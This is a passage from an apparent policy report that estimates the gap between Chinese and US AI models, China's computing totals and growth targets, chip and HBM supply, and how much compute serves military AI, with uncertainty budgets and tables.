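On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself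 illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

All the sources on how important distillation is are anonymous, and the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models doesn't prove that it matters, since better Chinese algorithms would have the same effect. If US companies withhold their best models for longer and Chinese progress then slows, distillation was probably important, because outsiders can't distill a company's internal models without breaking in.

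### How far Chinese models lag

Analysts can also compare the models directly, without estimating their capability from compute. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). It also finds that open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026.

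These lags depend on how they are measured. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so an earlier US model seldom has exactly the same score as a Chinese one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options, which are to compare the Chinese model with the US frontier model just below it, compare it with the one just above it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3, and Epoch AI has scores for the US models just below and just above it.

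| Comparison for DeepSeek-R1 | US date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model just below (o1-mini, 136.4) | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months |
| Frontier model just above (o1, 142.3) | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Straight line between the two | about 30 October 2024 | 2.7 months |

scaling01 prefers smooth lines, which seems right for a trend, though they can hide a sudden jump by one country.

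Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret, because a small one can represent months of progress. An 8-point gap on the ECI does, though it is only about 5 per cent of a score of 150. The 2.7 per cent performance gap that Stanford found between the top US and Chinese models, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), therefore may not mean parity. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate 8 points would take seven months, not the four that Epoch AI reports for open models, so the frontier was probably moving faster in 2026.

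Public models may also be well behind the best internal ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3, which was 6.9 points above its best public model, Fable 5.2, or about six months of progress at 14 points a year. Laboratories that publish weights soon after training have less hidden capability than those that hold models back. The lag between public American and Chinese models could therefore understate the American lead, or overstate it if a Chinese developer were withholding a much better model. The possibility of hidden models is the main reason to estimate capability from compute, although a chip total can't show whether they exist.

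### An uncertainty budget

To estimate the effective compute of China's best model, released or not, a US analyst could multiply four inputs. Each input has an assumed 90 per cent range, expressed here as a factor. A factor of 3 means the true value probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate.

| Input | Assumed factor either way | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
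| Chip stock | 1.63 | 8% |
| Share of the stock in one run | 3 | 43% |
| Duration and training utilisation | 1.5 | 6% |
| Algorithms | 3 | 43% |

The factor for the stock comes from Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, since each end is a factor of 1.63 from the geometric midpoint. The factor of 3 for the share used in one run would cover 1 to 9 per cent, around a central value of 3 per cent. The factor for algorithms has to cover everything that makes one developer's computation more effective than another's, including distillation.

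If the errors are independent and lognormal (meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve), the squares of the logarithms add up:

combined factor = exp(√[(ln 1.63)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²]) ≈ 5.4

If the analyst knew the stock exactly, the first term would drop out and the result would be 5.0. With the ministry's 2.2 million H100e, 3 per cent of them in one run, and the earlier assumptions of 90 days and 35 per cent utilisation, the central estimate is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range from 3.4 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^26. Knowing the stock exactly, with the same central estimate, would narrow the range to between 3.6 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^26. Both ranges start well below the 10^26 FLOP that Anthropic gives as the ceiling for most of its 2026 models and almost reach the computation for GPT-6 Astra.

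Knowing the exact compute stock improves a capability estimate only slightly. Under the rough assumption that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 14 ECI points, or about one year of progress at the frontier, an analyst could estimate a model's score to within about 10.2 points either way using outside estimates of the stock, and about 9.8 points using the exact figure. Direct testing is more precise: Epoch AI could test DeepSeek-V3.2, and its range of 141.4 to 146.7 extends only about 3 points below the score and 2 above it. An analyst would therefore rely on compute only for models they couldn't test, and even then the 10-point margin doesn't account for any change in the relationship between effective compute and capability.

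How much the total matters depends on what else the analyst knows:

| Assumptions | Factor with outside estimates of the stock | Factor with an exact stock |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Algorithms uncertain by 4.5 (3-fold to 60-fold over one year) | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Share in one run known to within 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Share and algorithms both known to within 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Stock uncertain by 3 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
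| Stock uncertain by 3, share and algorithms known to within 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Stock uncertain by 10 | 17 | 5.0 |

An exact total would be much more useful if the analyst's own estimate of the stock were poor. Estimates for China aren't poor now, but they could become so if China made most of its chips at home and stopped publishing figures. Estimates could also be poor for a small country that nobody had studied. The total would also be more useful to a government with good intelligence on everything else. A rival that had recruited an engineer at the leading laboratory might know the share and the algorithms quite well, but it would probably also know the size of the run and wouldn't need the total.

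Assuming that the chip stock and the share of it used in one training run are independent could make the total look more useful than it is. If China has more chips than analysts believe because they overlooked many weak chips in small centres, then the share used in one run is lower than they believe, and the two errors partly cancel. An analyst who corrected only the stock would end up with a worse estimate.

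### Testing the method on DeepSeek

DeepSeek makes a good test because an outsider knew something about its hardware before its models became famous. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's chip before the H100. At 312 trillion FLOP/s each in FP16, they equal about 3,100 H100e. An analyst in late 2024 could have reasoned as follows:

1. In 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, the cluster can do about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP.
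2. Meta had disclosed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, which came out in July 2024 and scores 127.7 on the ECI. DeepSeek's largest run would be less than a quarter of that.
3. By January 2025, six months of algorithmic progress at 3-fold to 60-fold a year would multiply DeepSeek's computation by between 1.7 and 7.7. Its effective compute would then be 0.4 to 1.7 times Llama's.
4. At 14 points for every tenfold increase, its best model should score between 122 and 131.

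The compute estimate held up well. DeepSeek trained V3 on a different cluster, of 2,048 H800s, but R1's total was still about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half of what the analyst would have allowed for. But the capability prediction was much too low. R1 scored 139.3, eight points above the top of the predicted range and only three below o1, the best US model at the time.

Reinforcement learning explains a good part of the surprise. OpenAI had gained 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 with no change in pretraining loss. Adding the same gain to the prediction gives 137 to 146, a range that includes R1's score. An analyst who had seen OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024 and assumed that DeepSeek could copy the method would have been about right. But the version of V3 released in March 2025, which is not a dedicated reasoning model, scored 136.5, also above the 123 to 135 that the same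 calculation gives for that date. DeepSeek had improved it with techniques from its work on R1. Better algorithms than Meta's probably also contributed, and distillation may have, but an analyst can't separate the two using hardware data.

DeepSeek's later releases are harder still to explain by hardware. The company kept building on V3's pretraining and did not start again from scratch, yet its scores rose by 8 points between March and September 2025. Measured against the first US model with at least the same score, which gives the shortest lag, its models compare as follows:

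| DeepSeek model | Date | ECI | First US model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.7 | o1, December 2024 | 5 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144.7 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 8 |

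A forecast based on the national supply of chips would have had similar trouble. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) calculated that Huawei's Ascend chips could together perform about 10^28 operations a year, some 2,500 times the computation for R1. Blablová and Rahman thought this was probably still not enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Huawei clusters ran inefficiently. They expected China to be able to train frontier models at a higher cost, but to remain at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for the rest of the decade. Two months later, V3.2-Exp was about five months behind the United States. Their judgement about hardware could still be entirely correct, since a country several years behind in chips can be only several months behind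 in models.

An analyst who had only China's national total would have estimated model capability less accurately than one who knew about High-Flyer's cluster. The total doesn't indicate that the model most worth tracking would come from a hedge fund's laboratory with a few thousand H100e, even though Alibaba and ByteDance had far more.

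## Estimating development timelines from successive totals

China's official total grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026. If that rate continued, the country could carry out a training run ten times as large after 2.3 years, even without better algorithms. The government's target for 2030 implies growth of only about 40 per cent a year, and at that rate the same tenfold increase would take 6.8 years. Assuming that better algorithms also tripled the value of computation every year, the two dates would be much closer together, at 1.1 and 1.6 years.

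### Errors that cancel between totals

An analyst who doesn't know whether operators reported dense or sparse ratings can't tell whether China had 1.1 or 2.2 million H100e in June 2026. The growth rate is the same in either case if operators used the same ratings a year earlier, because halving both totals leaves their ratio at 2.77. Missing the same share of sites in every survey doesn't change the growth rate either.

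The error returns if reporting habits change. Suppose nobody used sparse ratings in June 2025, but they made up half of the June 2026 total. Dense capacity would then be about 1,640 EFLOPS, and true growth 108 per cent.

An analyst also can't work out from a growth rate alone when a country will cross a fixed line such as 10^27 FLOP, because the date depends on the size of the country's largest run today. An analyst who underestimates that run by a factor of two will predict a date eight months too late at 177 per cent annual growth, and two years too late at 40 per cent.

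### Sudden changes in a series

A jump in the total can reflect a rapid build-up or a change in how computing power is counted. People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) compared the ministry's 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 with 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 and called the difference a significant increase. If both totals were counted the same way, computing power would have grown almost ninefold in six months.

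*全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, by the National Data Resource Survey Working Group, gives the 90 EFLOPS as 32 per cent of a national total of 280 EFLOPS. *数字中国发展报告（2024年）*, by the National Data Administration (2025), gives that total in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. An H100 does about 15 times as many operations per second in FP16 as in ordinary FP32, so the change of format could explain the whole jump.

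Supply data are also evidence against a build-up. An increase of 698 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 706,000 H100e. Nvidia's H20 sales to China that spring were less than 70,000 H100e, and Huawei shipped about 805,000 Ascend chips, each weaker than an H100, in all of 2025. IDC's estimate for 2024 was already 725 EFLOPS, so the real growth in those six months may have been quite small.

Joining the two agencies' series also creates a false surge. An analyst who compares the ministry's June 2026 figure with the July figure that Gao and Xiang report would see a 12 per cent rise in one month, but the NDA's own figures rose by only 2 per cent.

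A shortage can be harder to see in successive totals than a surge. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and fell short of the company's plan, according to China Securities Journal's *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, blamed GPU supply, saying the company had been unable to buy GPUs for long periods. Yet the NDA's national total roughly doubled in the second half of 2025. A rival watching only that total would have missed that one of China's largest AI developers was short of chips.

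Regional totals help distinguish a change in counting rules from a real increase in chips. A new counting rule changes the figures for many regions on the same date, while new chips arrive at particular sites over several months and need electricity. A secret build-up might not affect the totals at all, since a state hiding chips would leave them out.

### China's growth rate and the 2030 target

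China's growth has slowed in percentage terms since the spring of 2026, but not in the number of EFLOPS added.

| Period | Ministry's total (EFLOPS) | Growth as an annual rate | Added per quarter (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to March 2026 | 788 to 1,882 | 219% | 365 |
| March to June 2026 | 1,882 to 2,185 | 82% | 303 |
| June to September 2026 | 2,185 to 2,592 | 98% | 407 |

Zhou and Zhao report growth of 146 per cent for the year to September. That figure includes the rapid growth of the previous winter, some of which may have come from better counting. Over the six months to September, the annualised growth rate was about 90 per cent.

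The ministry's plan for the communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), sets the target of 9,800 EFLOPS in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. The 2025 figure matches the NDA's total for the end of that year, so the target probably refers to the end of 2030. Reaching it would take annual growth of 44 per cent from the end of 2025, 40 per cent from June 2026, or 37 per cent from September 2026. If the target referred to the start of 2030, the annual rate from June 2026 would be 53 per cent.

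The plan does not say whether the target is binding. Henan Provincial Government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) says "will reach", which could be a forecast or an instruction. The 2023 plan that CSET translated was clearer, saying that computing of all kinds would exceed 300 EFLOPS by 2025. If the planners were using FP32, as the NDA did in its 2024 report, China had 280 EFLOPS a year before the deadline, and the old target was a fairly realistic floor.

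The new target is probably a planning figure that officials can use to arrange electricity, land and networks. Meeting it requires adding only 424 EFLOPS a quarter from September 2026, about the same as China added in the latest quarter. The planners may have expected installation to continue at its current pace. If the total instead kept growing by 90 per cent a year, China would reach 9,800 EFLOPS in autumn 2028, more than two years early.

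The People's Daily article reported an industry forecast of just over 40 per cent growth for 2025, but capacity more than doubled that year if IDC's 725 EFLOPS is a fair starting point. An analyst should therefore not treat 40 per cent as an upper limit. The ministry will also review the plan halfway through and could raise the target then.

### The time to a tenfold larger run

If the stock of chips grows by a factor g each year and better algorithms multiply the value of each operation by a, the time to a tenfold increase in effective training compute is

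t = ln 10 ÷ (ln g + ln a)

For growth of 177 per cent, g is 2.77. Without algorithmic progress, a is 1, so its logarithm is zero and t is 2.3 years. The table also uses 3 and 60 for a, the lowest and highest estimates that Barnett collected. The last row assumes that China keeps adding 407 EFLOPS a quarter, so its percentage growth falls over time.

| Growth of the chip stock | Hardware alone (years) | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 60-fold a year |
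|---|---|---|---|
| 177% a year | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 90% a year | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 40% a year | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 407 EFLOPS a quarter | 14.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The estimates in the hardware column range from about two years to fourteen, but even slow algorithmic progress narrows the range to six months. A rival who wants to know when China's models will improve by a given amount therefore learns little from the growth of the total. The growth rate is more useful for comparing two countries. If both benefit equally from better algorithms, those gains cancel out, and the difference in hardware growth determines which country pulls ahead.

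These dates also assume that the largest run always gets the same share of the chips. A government that tripled this share could immediately make the run three times as large. At 40 per cent growth and with no better algorithms, the tenfold run would then be 3.6 years away instead of 6.8.

The share of compute used for training could also fall, because much of China's new capacity may go to inference. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) describes a report by IDC and Inspur that found token use was surging exponentially, driven by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). The extra chips could still help training indirectly. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

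Timeline estimates also depend on how the new chips are distributed among sites. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), pretraining a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, while much smaller centres are enough for fine-tuning and inference. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each, and the ministry's plan calls for some clusters of 100,000 or more. A rival would learn more about the largest possible training run from a regular count of those sites than from another national total.

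### Checking the trend against chip supply

An outside forecast from the first half of 2026 put China's chip acquisitions for that year at the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000, not counting chips rented abroad. Blablová and Rahman list the B300's peak FP16 performance as 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, or about 2.5 H100e, so the forecast comes to 0.8 million H100e, with a range of 0.4 to 1.5 million.

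The official total rose faster than that. It was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and had grown by about 1 million H100e by September 2026. Another quarter like the last would bring the year's growth to 1.4 million H100e, which is within the forecast's range but close to the top.

Huawei may account for most of the difference. In the forecast, Huawei's Ascend chips supply about a quarter of the new compute, or 0.2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or 0.88 million H100e. About half are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower type of memory and so avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the main limit in the earlier forecast. With Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, the forecast rises to about 1.5 million H100e, close to the official growth. The match could be partly luck, because many of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will not be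 running until 2027.

Future growth in the official total depends heavily on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Ascend chips use Chinese HBM. Unless smuggled HBM or slower memory makes up the shortfall, the official total should grow more slowly at some point in 2027. The tighter US rules of November 2026 make it less likely that imports will compensate.

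Chinese HBM production is growing fast from this low base. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its monthly HBM wafer starts from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei could then produce around 1 million H100e a year using only Chinese HBM. To meet the 2030 target, China would need to add an average of 1.7 million H100e a year from September 2026. If Huawei kept its present share of domestic production, roughly three-quarters, all Chinese makers would produce about 1.3 million in 2028, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere.

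The target looks ambitious for 2028 but could be far too low for 2030. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone, more than the target for China's entire stock. This case assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM.

Huawei's roadmap adds to the uncertainty about the later years. The company plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger packages, since the manufacturing process will improve transistor density by only about 20 per cent. The first Ascend with circuits stacked in two layers is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the density of a much more advanced process by 2031. An analyst who extrapolated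 the total past 2028 would be relying on techniques that Huawei has so far used only in phone chips.

China can also fall further behind while its total grows quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the 20 million that all sellers had delivered worldwide by the end of 2025. The world's stock would therefore more than double that year, while China's official total grew by about 90 per cent.

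### The delay between chips and models

A chip affects a country's models long after someone begins to make it.

| Step | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From wafer to finished chip | 5 months | Epoch AI's production model |
| Installing delivered chips | 3 to 6 months | Epoch AI's range of one to two quarters |
| Pretraining | 3 months | assumption, as in earlier examples |
| Reinforcement learning, testing and release | 3 months | assumption |

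On these figures, a model comes out 14 to 17 months after the factory starts making the chips that trained it. Building the data centre need not add much time, because a company can do it while waiting for the chips. Huanqiu's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号* describes a centre in Jinan that Inspur assembled from 119 prefabricated containers and put into operation 120 days after starting work.

The delay between a declared total and the release of models that use the added capacity depends on when a chip enters the total. If the ministry's September 2026 figure counts installed chips, models that use all that capacity could be released from about March 2027. If it counts chips on delivery, they would be released between June and September 2027. Either way, a rival who sees a sudden jump in the total has at least a few months' warning before release, but the developer can use the model internally as soon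 as training ends.

Annual declarations could remove the warning. Chips installed in January would first appear in the total for 31 December, by which time a model trained on them could have been in use since the summer. Quarterly totals, published within three weeks as China's are now, would usually show the chips before the model was ready.

Some chips take much longer to become useful for training because of their software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. As the share of domestic chips rises, the delay between a larger compute total and a larger training run could grow, at least until Huawei's software improves.

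### Computation as research staff

The tenfold calculation treats hardware and algorithms as independent. That was a reasonable simplification when people did nearly all the research, even though their experiments needed chips. AI agents now do some of the work, so a developer with spare chips can run more agents in place of extra researchers.

Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. That share could grow quickly, because a developer can start more agents much faster than it can hire people.

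Suppose each researcher at a laboratory uses $2,400 of computing a day to run agents. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for 50 H100s running around the clock. A laboratory with 1,000 such researchers would need 50,000 H100e for its agents. That is about 2 per cent of China's official total in September 2026, and enough for a substantial training run.

Faster research would shorten every timeline. For illustration, if research agents raised algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 6-fold a year, the wait for a tenfold increase in effective compute would fall from 13 months to 10 at 177 per cent annual hardware growth, and from 19 months to 13 at 40 per cent. A country with slow chip growth therefore saves more time from faster algorithmic progress, provided it has enough chips for both the agents and the experiments they design. Agents can't replace those experiments, and a developer that gives more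 chips to agents has fewer left for training, so its largest training runs could stop growing even while its models improved faster than before.

Chinese developers' public models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Their research agents may trail by more, because US companies can use internal models that are better than their public ones.

Pachocki thinks a burst of algorithmic breakthroughs is possible as early as 2027. If AI helps bring it about, the past relationship between chips and algorithmic progress will be a poor guide to what follows. An analyst could still use successive totals to project China's hardware into the 2030s, but would have little basis for predicting when that hardware could produce particular models.

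## Estimating military AI priorities

In 90 days, a military cluster of 20,000 H100e could do a training run more than ten times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The cluster would be less than 1 per cent of China's official total of 2.2 million H100e for June 2026. If a rival knew that total to within 5 per cent, the margin of error would be 110,000 H100e, enough for five such clusters. Comparing totals from two dates wouldn't reveal the cluster either, because China was adding 20,000 H100e every four or five days in the summer of 2026.

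A rival therefore needs more than the total to estimate how much computing serves the armed forces. It could ask for a separate military figure in the declaration, subtract civilian demand from the total, or combine the total with purchase records, budgets, images of sites and intercepted communications.

### A separate military line

If declarations had a line for military chips, a rival could read the figure directly. Successive declarations would also show changes in priorities. If the military line rose from 20,000 to 80,000 H100e while the total grew by 90 per cent, the military's share of the total would have roughly doubled.

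It is hard to decide which chips count as military. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the logistics force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded Paratera, a commercial provider, a contract for GPU time worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). At $2 per chip-hour, that is enough to run about 160 chips for a year. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, so a count by owner or location would list them as civilian. A military that wanted to reduce its share of such a count could rent 20,000 chips in the same way.

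Universities are also hard to classify. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on missiles and military aircraft. It bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026, but they were for its management school, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Its cybersecurity school had rented two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months. Each rental cost about as much as buying one H200.

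The United States would have similar trouble. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced two supercomputers, according to the American Institute of Physics. Mission is for work on nuclear weapons, while Vision will support research in national security, materials science and energy. The Energy Department's planned Solstice system will have 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100e. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* gives its purposes as energy, security and discovery science. The decision to count Solstice as military or not could affect the American estimate more than a dozen clusters of 20,000 H100e would.

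### Subtracting civilian demand

Corvino trusts the figure of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial systems less than any other input to the estimate of China's AI workload. This is because there is almost no public information about military AI, and nobody knows how much data-centre computing China's 600 to 700 million cameras need. At Corvino's 55 per cent utilisation for inference, that workload requires about 82,000 installed H100e.

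An analyst might try to improve on this guess by subtracting the civilian workload from the official total:

1. Corvino's minimum stock for all of China's AI work is 558,000 H100e.
2. Removing the 82,000 for surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial systems leaves 476,000 for everything else.
3. Subtracting 476,000 from the official 2.2 million leaves a residual of about 1.7 million H100e.

The residual is about 20 times the 82,000 it is meant to measure. Most of it is probably idle chips, chips awaiting installation, and civilian work that Corvino missed or underestimated. The 476,000 includes training by five state and military-adjacent organisations, so it isn't purely civilian either.

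To detect a cluster of 20,000 H100e this way, the analyst would need a combined error of less than 20,000 in the total and the civilian estimate. Corvino's range for business use alone is 20,000 to 70,000, so even a perfectly accurate total would not be enough.

Subtraction works better on smaller totals. In a country with 60,000 H100e, a military cluster of 20,000 would be a third of the stock, while a 5 per cent error in the total would be 3,000. The same cluster would be about 17 per cent of the capacity that Hohhot reported in June 2026. So a small country, or a large one that publishes regional figures, has more reason to worry about this method than China does about its national total.

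### What Chinese purchase records show

Rivals can learn much more about what a military wants AI for from its purchase records than from a compute total. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for systems to detect ships and submarines, counter American satellites, or help commanders make decisions. Others were for tools to generate and detect deepfakes. None was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes.

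The chip orders in these records are also small. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to study electromagnetic and infrared signatures using DeepSeek and Alibaba models, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. WireScreen found more than 540 military and government records from 2019 to 2025 that name a chip model. If each record were an order for sixteen H100s, they would add up to 8,640 chips, or 0.4 per cent of the June 2026 total.

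The largest contract WireScreen found was for a 474-server cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, for about $55 million. With eight H100s in each server, the cluster would have about 3,800 H100e. But the price works out to $116,000 per server, less than half the 2025 price of eight H100s, so the cluster probably has fewer or weaker chips.

Nvidia has used these small numbers in its defence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, a company spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents show. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and the records can't settle the matter because they omit classified purchases. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents don't allow them to assess the scale of the PLA's use of American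 chips. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to working systems.

Some public purchases are also easy to miss. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes restricted Nvidia chips inside large orders for many different products. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic. Counting GPUs can also overstate AI purchases, since not all GPUs are for AI. One cyber unit wanted its GPU servers to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

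A rival can also use supplier lists to find military users. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations that won AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Most of the top suppliers are state-owned firms and research institutes with old ties to the military, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts reported no state ownership. An analyst who counted only traditional defence companies' computing as military would miss most of these 338 suppliers, but counting all of them would include a great deal of civilian computing.

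The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that China was trying to get around export controls to obtain advanced chips for its military, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The procurement research supports that conclusion, but neither the commission nor that research gives a figure for how many of these chips the military has.

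### What American budgets show

The Pentagon publishes far larger sums. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". The money would pay for government-owned systems, regional computing centres near the military's combatant commands, and smaller computers in containers for use in the field. The document requests another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", but the details are classified.

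If Congress approved the full $46 billion and half went on chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, it would buy about 740,000 H100e, a third of China's official total in June 2026. The real number could be very different, because the overview doesn't divide the money between chips, buildings and power. Still, a Chinese analyst could learn more about American military plans from the overview than from a US national total, in which even 740,000 H100e might be hard to detect.

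Budget figures can also mislead. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion request for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and hardened data centres. That request probably overlaps with the $46 billion, so adding the two could count the same chips twice.

### Combining the evidence

An analyst who already has good intelligence on military sites may not need the national total. Satellite images might show a new building at a military site with enough cooling equipment for about 42 MW, which could support a cluster of 20,000 H100e at Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e. An intercepted message about a delivery of 2,500 eight-chip servers would support that estimate, and purchase records might show which chips they were. The national total would only let the analyst calculate the cluster's share of the country's computing.

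American legislators also treat total compute and military use of AI as separate questions. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Jon Husted and Mark Warner, would require annual reports on China's AI for several years. The reports would have to cover the country's aggregate computing capacity, the chips of its five most capable organisations, and the locations and capacities of its data centres. A different part of the bill covers how far the PLA uses each leading Chinese model.

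Looking at models makes sense because the PLA's best AI may come from civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, including one to command groups of unmanned vehicles. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, dozens of procurement documents over six months called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. But once a company has published a model's weights, the military can use the model without any record of a purchase. The chips that trained it would correctly count as civilian, even though the armed forces benefited from them.

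### Small systems and borrowed chips

Many military uses of AI need little computation. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, which makes limits on large military models less effective. The PLA laboratory's request shows how far a few chips can go. A 70-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s, so sixteen could run eight copies. They could also adapt the model to a specialised task. Training it further on a billion tokens takes

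6 × 70 billion × 1 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

At 35 per cent utilisation, sixteen H100s would finish in about 21 hours. A program that recognises ships in radar images could be much smaller. These systems could matter a great deal in a war without noticeably changing the number of chips a country needs.

Other uses could take far more compute, such as analysing every satellite image and intercepted call as it arrives, or running thousands of AI agents in a cyber campaign. But a military need not own all the chips for this in peacetime, because most commercial AI chips can run military software. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law allows the state to requisition civilian resources, and the US Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones. If China redirected 5 per cent of its official stock, the PLA would gain 110,000 H100e, several times more than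 it appears to have bought, based on the public records.

Commercial data centres may lack the security, cleared staff and military network connections that classified work requires, so redirected chips would not suit every military use. The Pentagon wants its new centres to meet the US standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence, according to DefenseScoop. Commercial sites would be easier to use for less sensitive jobs, or to train a model that the military then ran elsewhere.

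A national total is therefore better evidence of the compute a country could use in a long war than of what its armed forces use now. Officials can't hide that wartime capacity by leaving the military's own chips out of the total, because most of the reserve is civilian.

### Counting or exempting military chips

Given Barnett's warning that states may refuse to let anyone track military chips, defence ministries would probably ask for an exemption from any declaration. An agreement could respond in three ways:

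| Rule | What a rival could infer | How a state could exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One total that includes military chips | the most computing that could serve the military, but not its present share | keep a site off the declaration altogether |
| A total with a separate military line | the declared military stock and its growth | rent commercial chips, or label military ones civilian |
| A total that exempts military chips | the military stock, roughly, if supply estimates are good | move chips to a military site |

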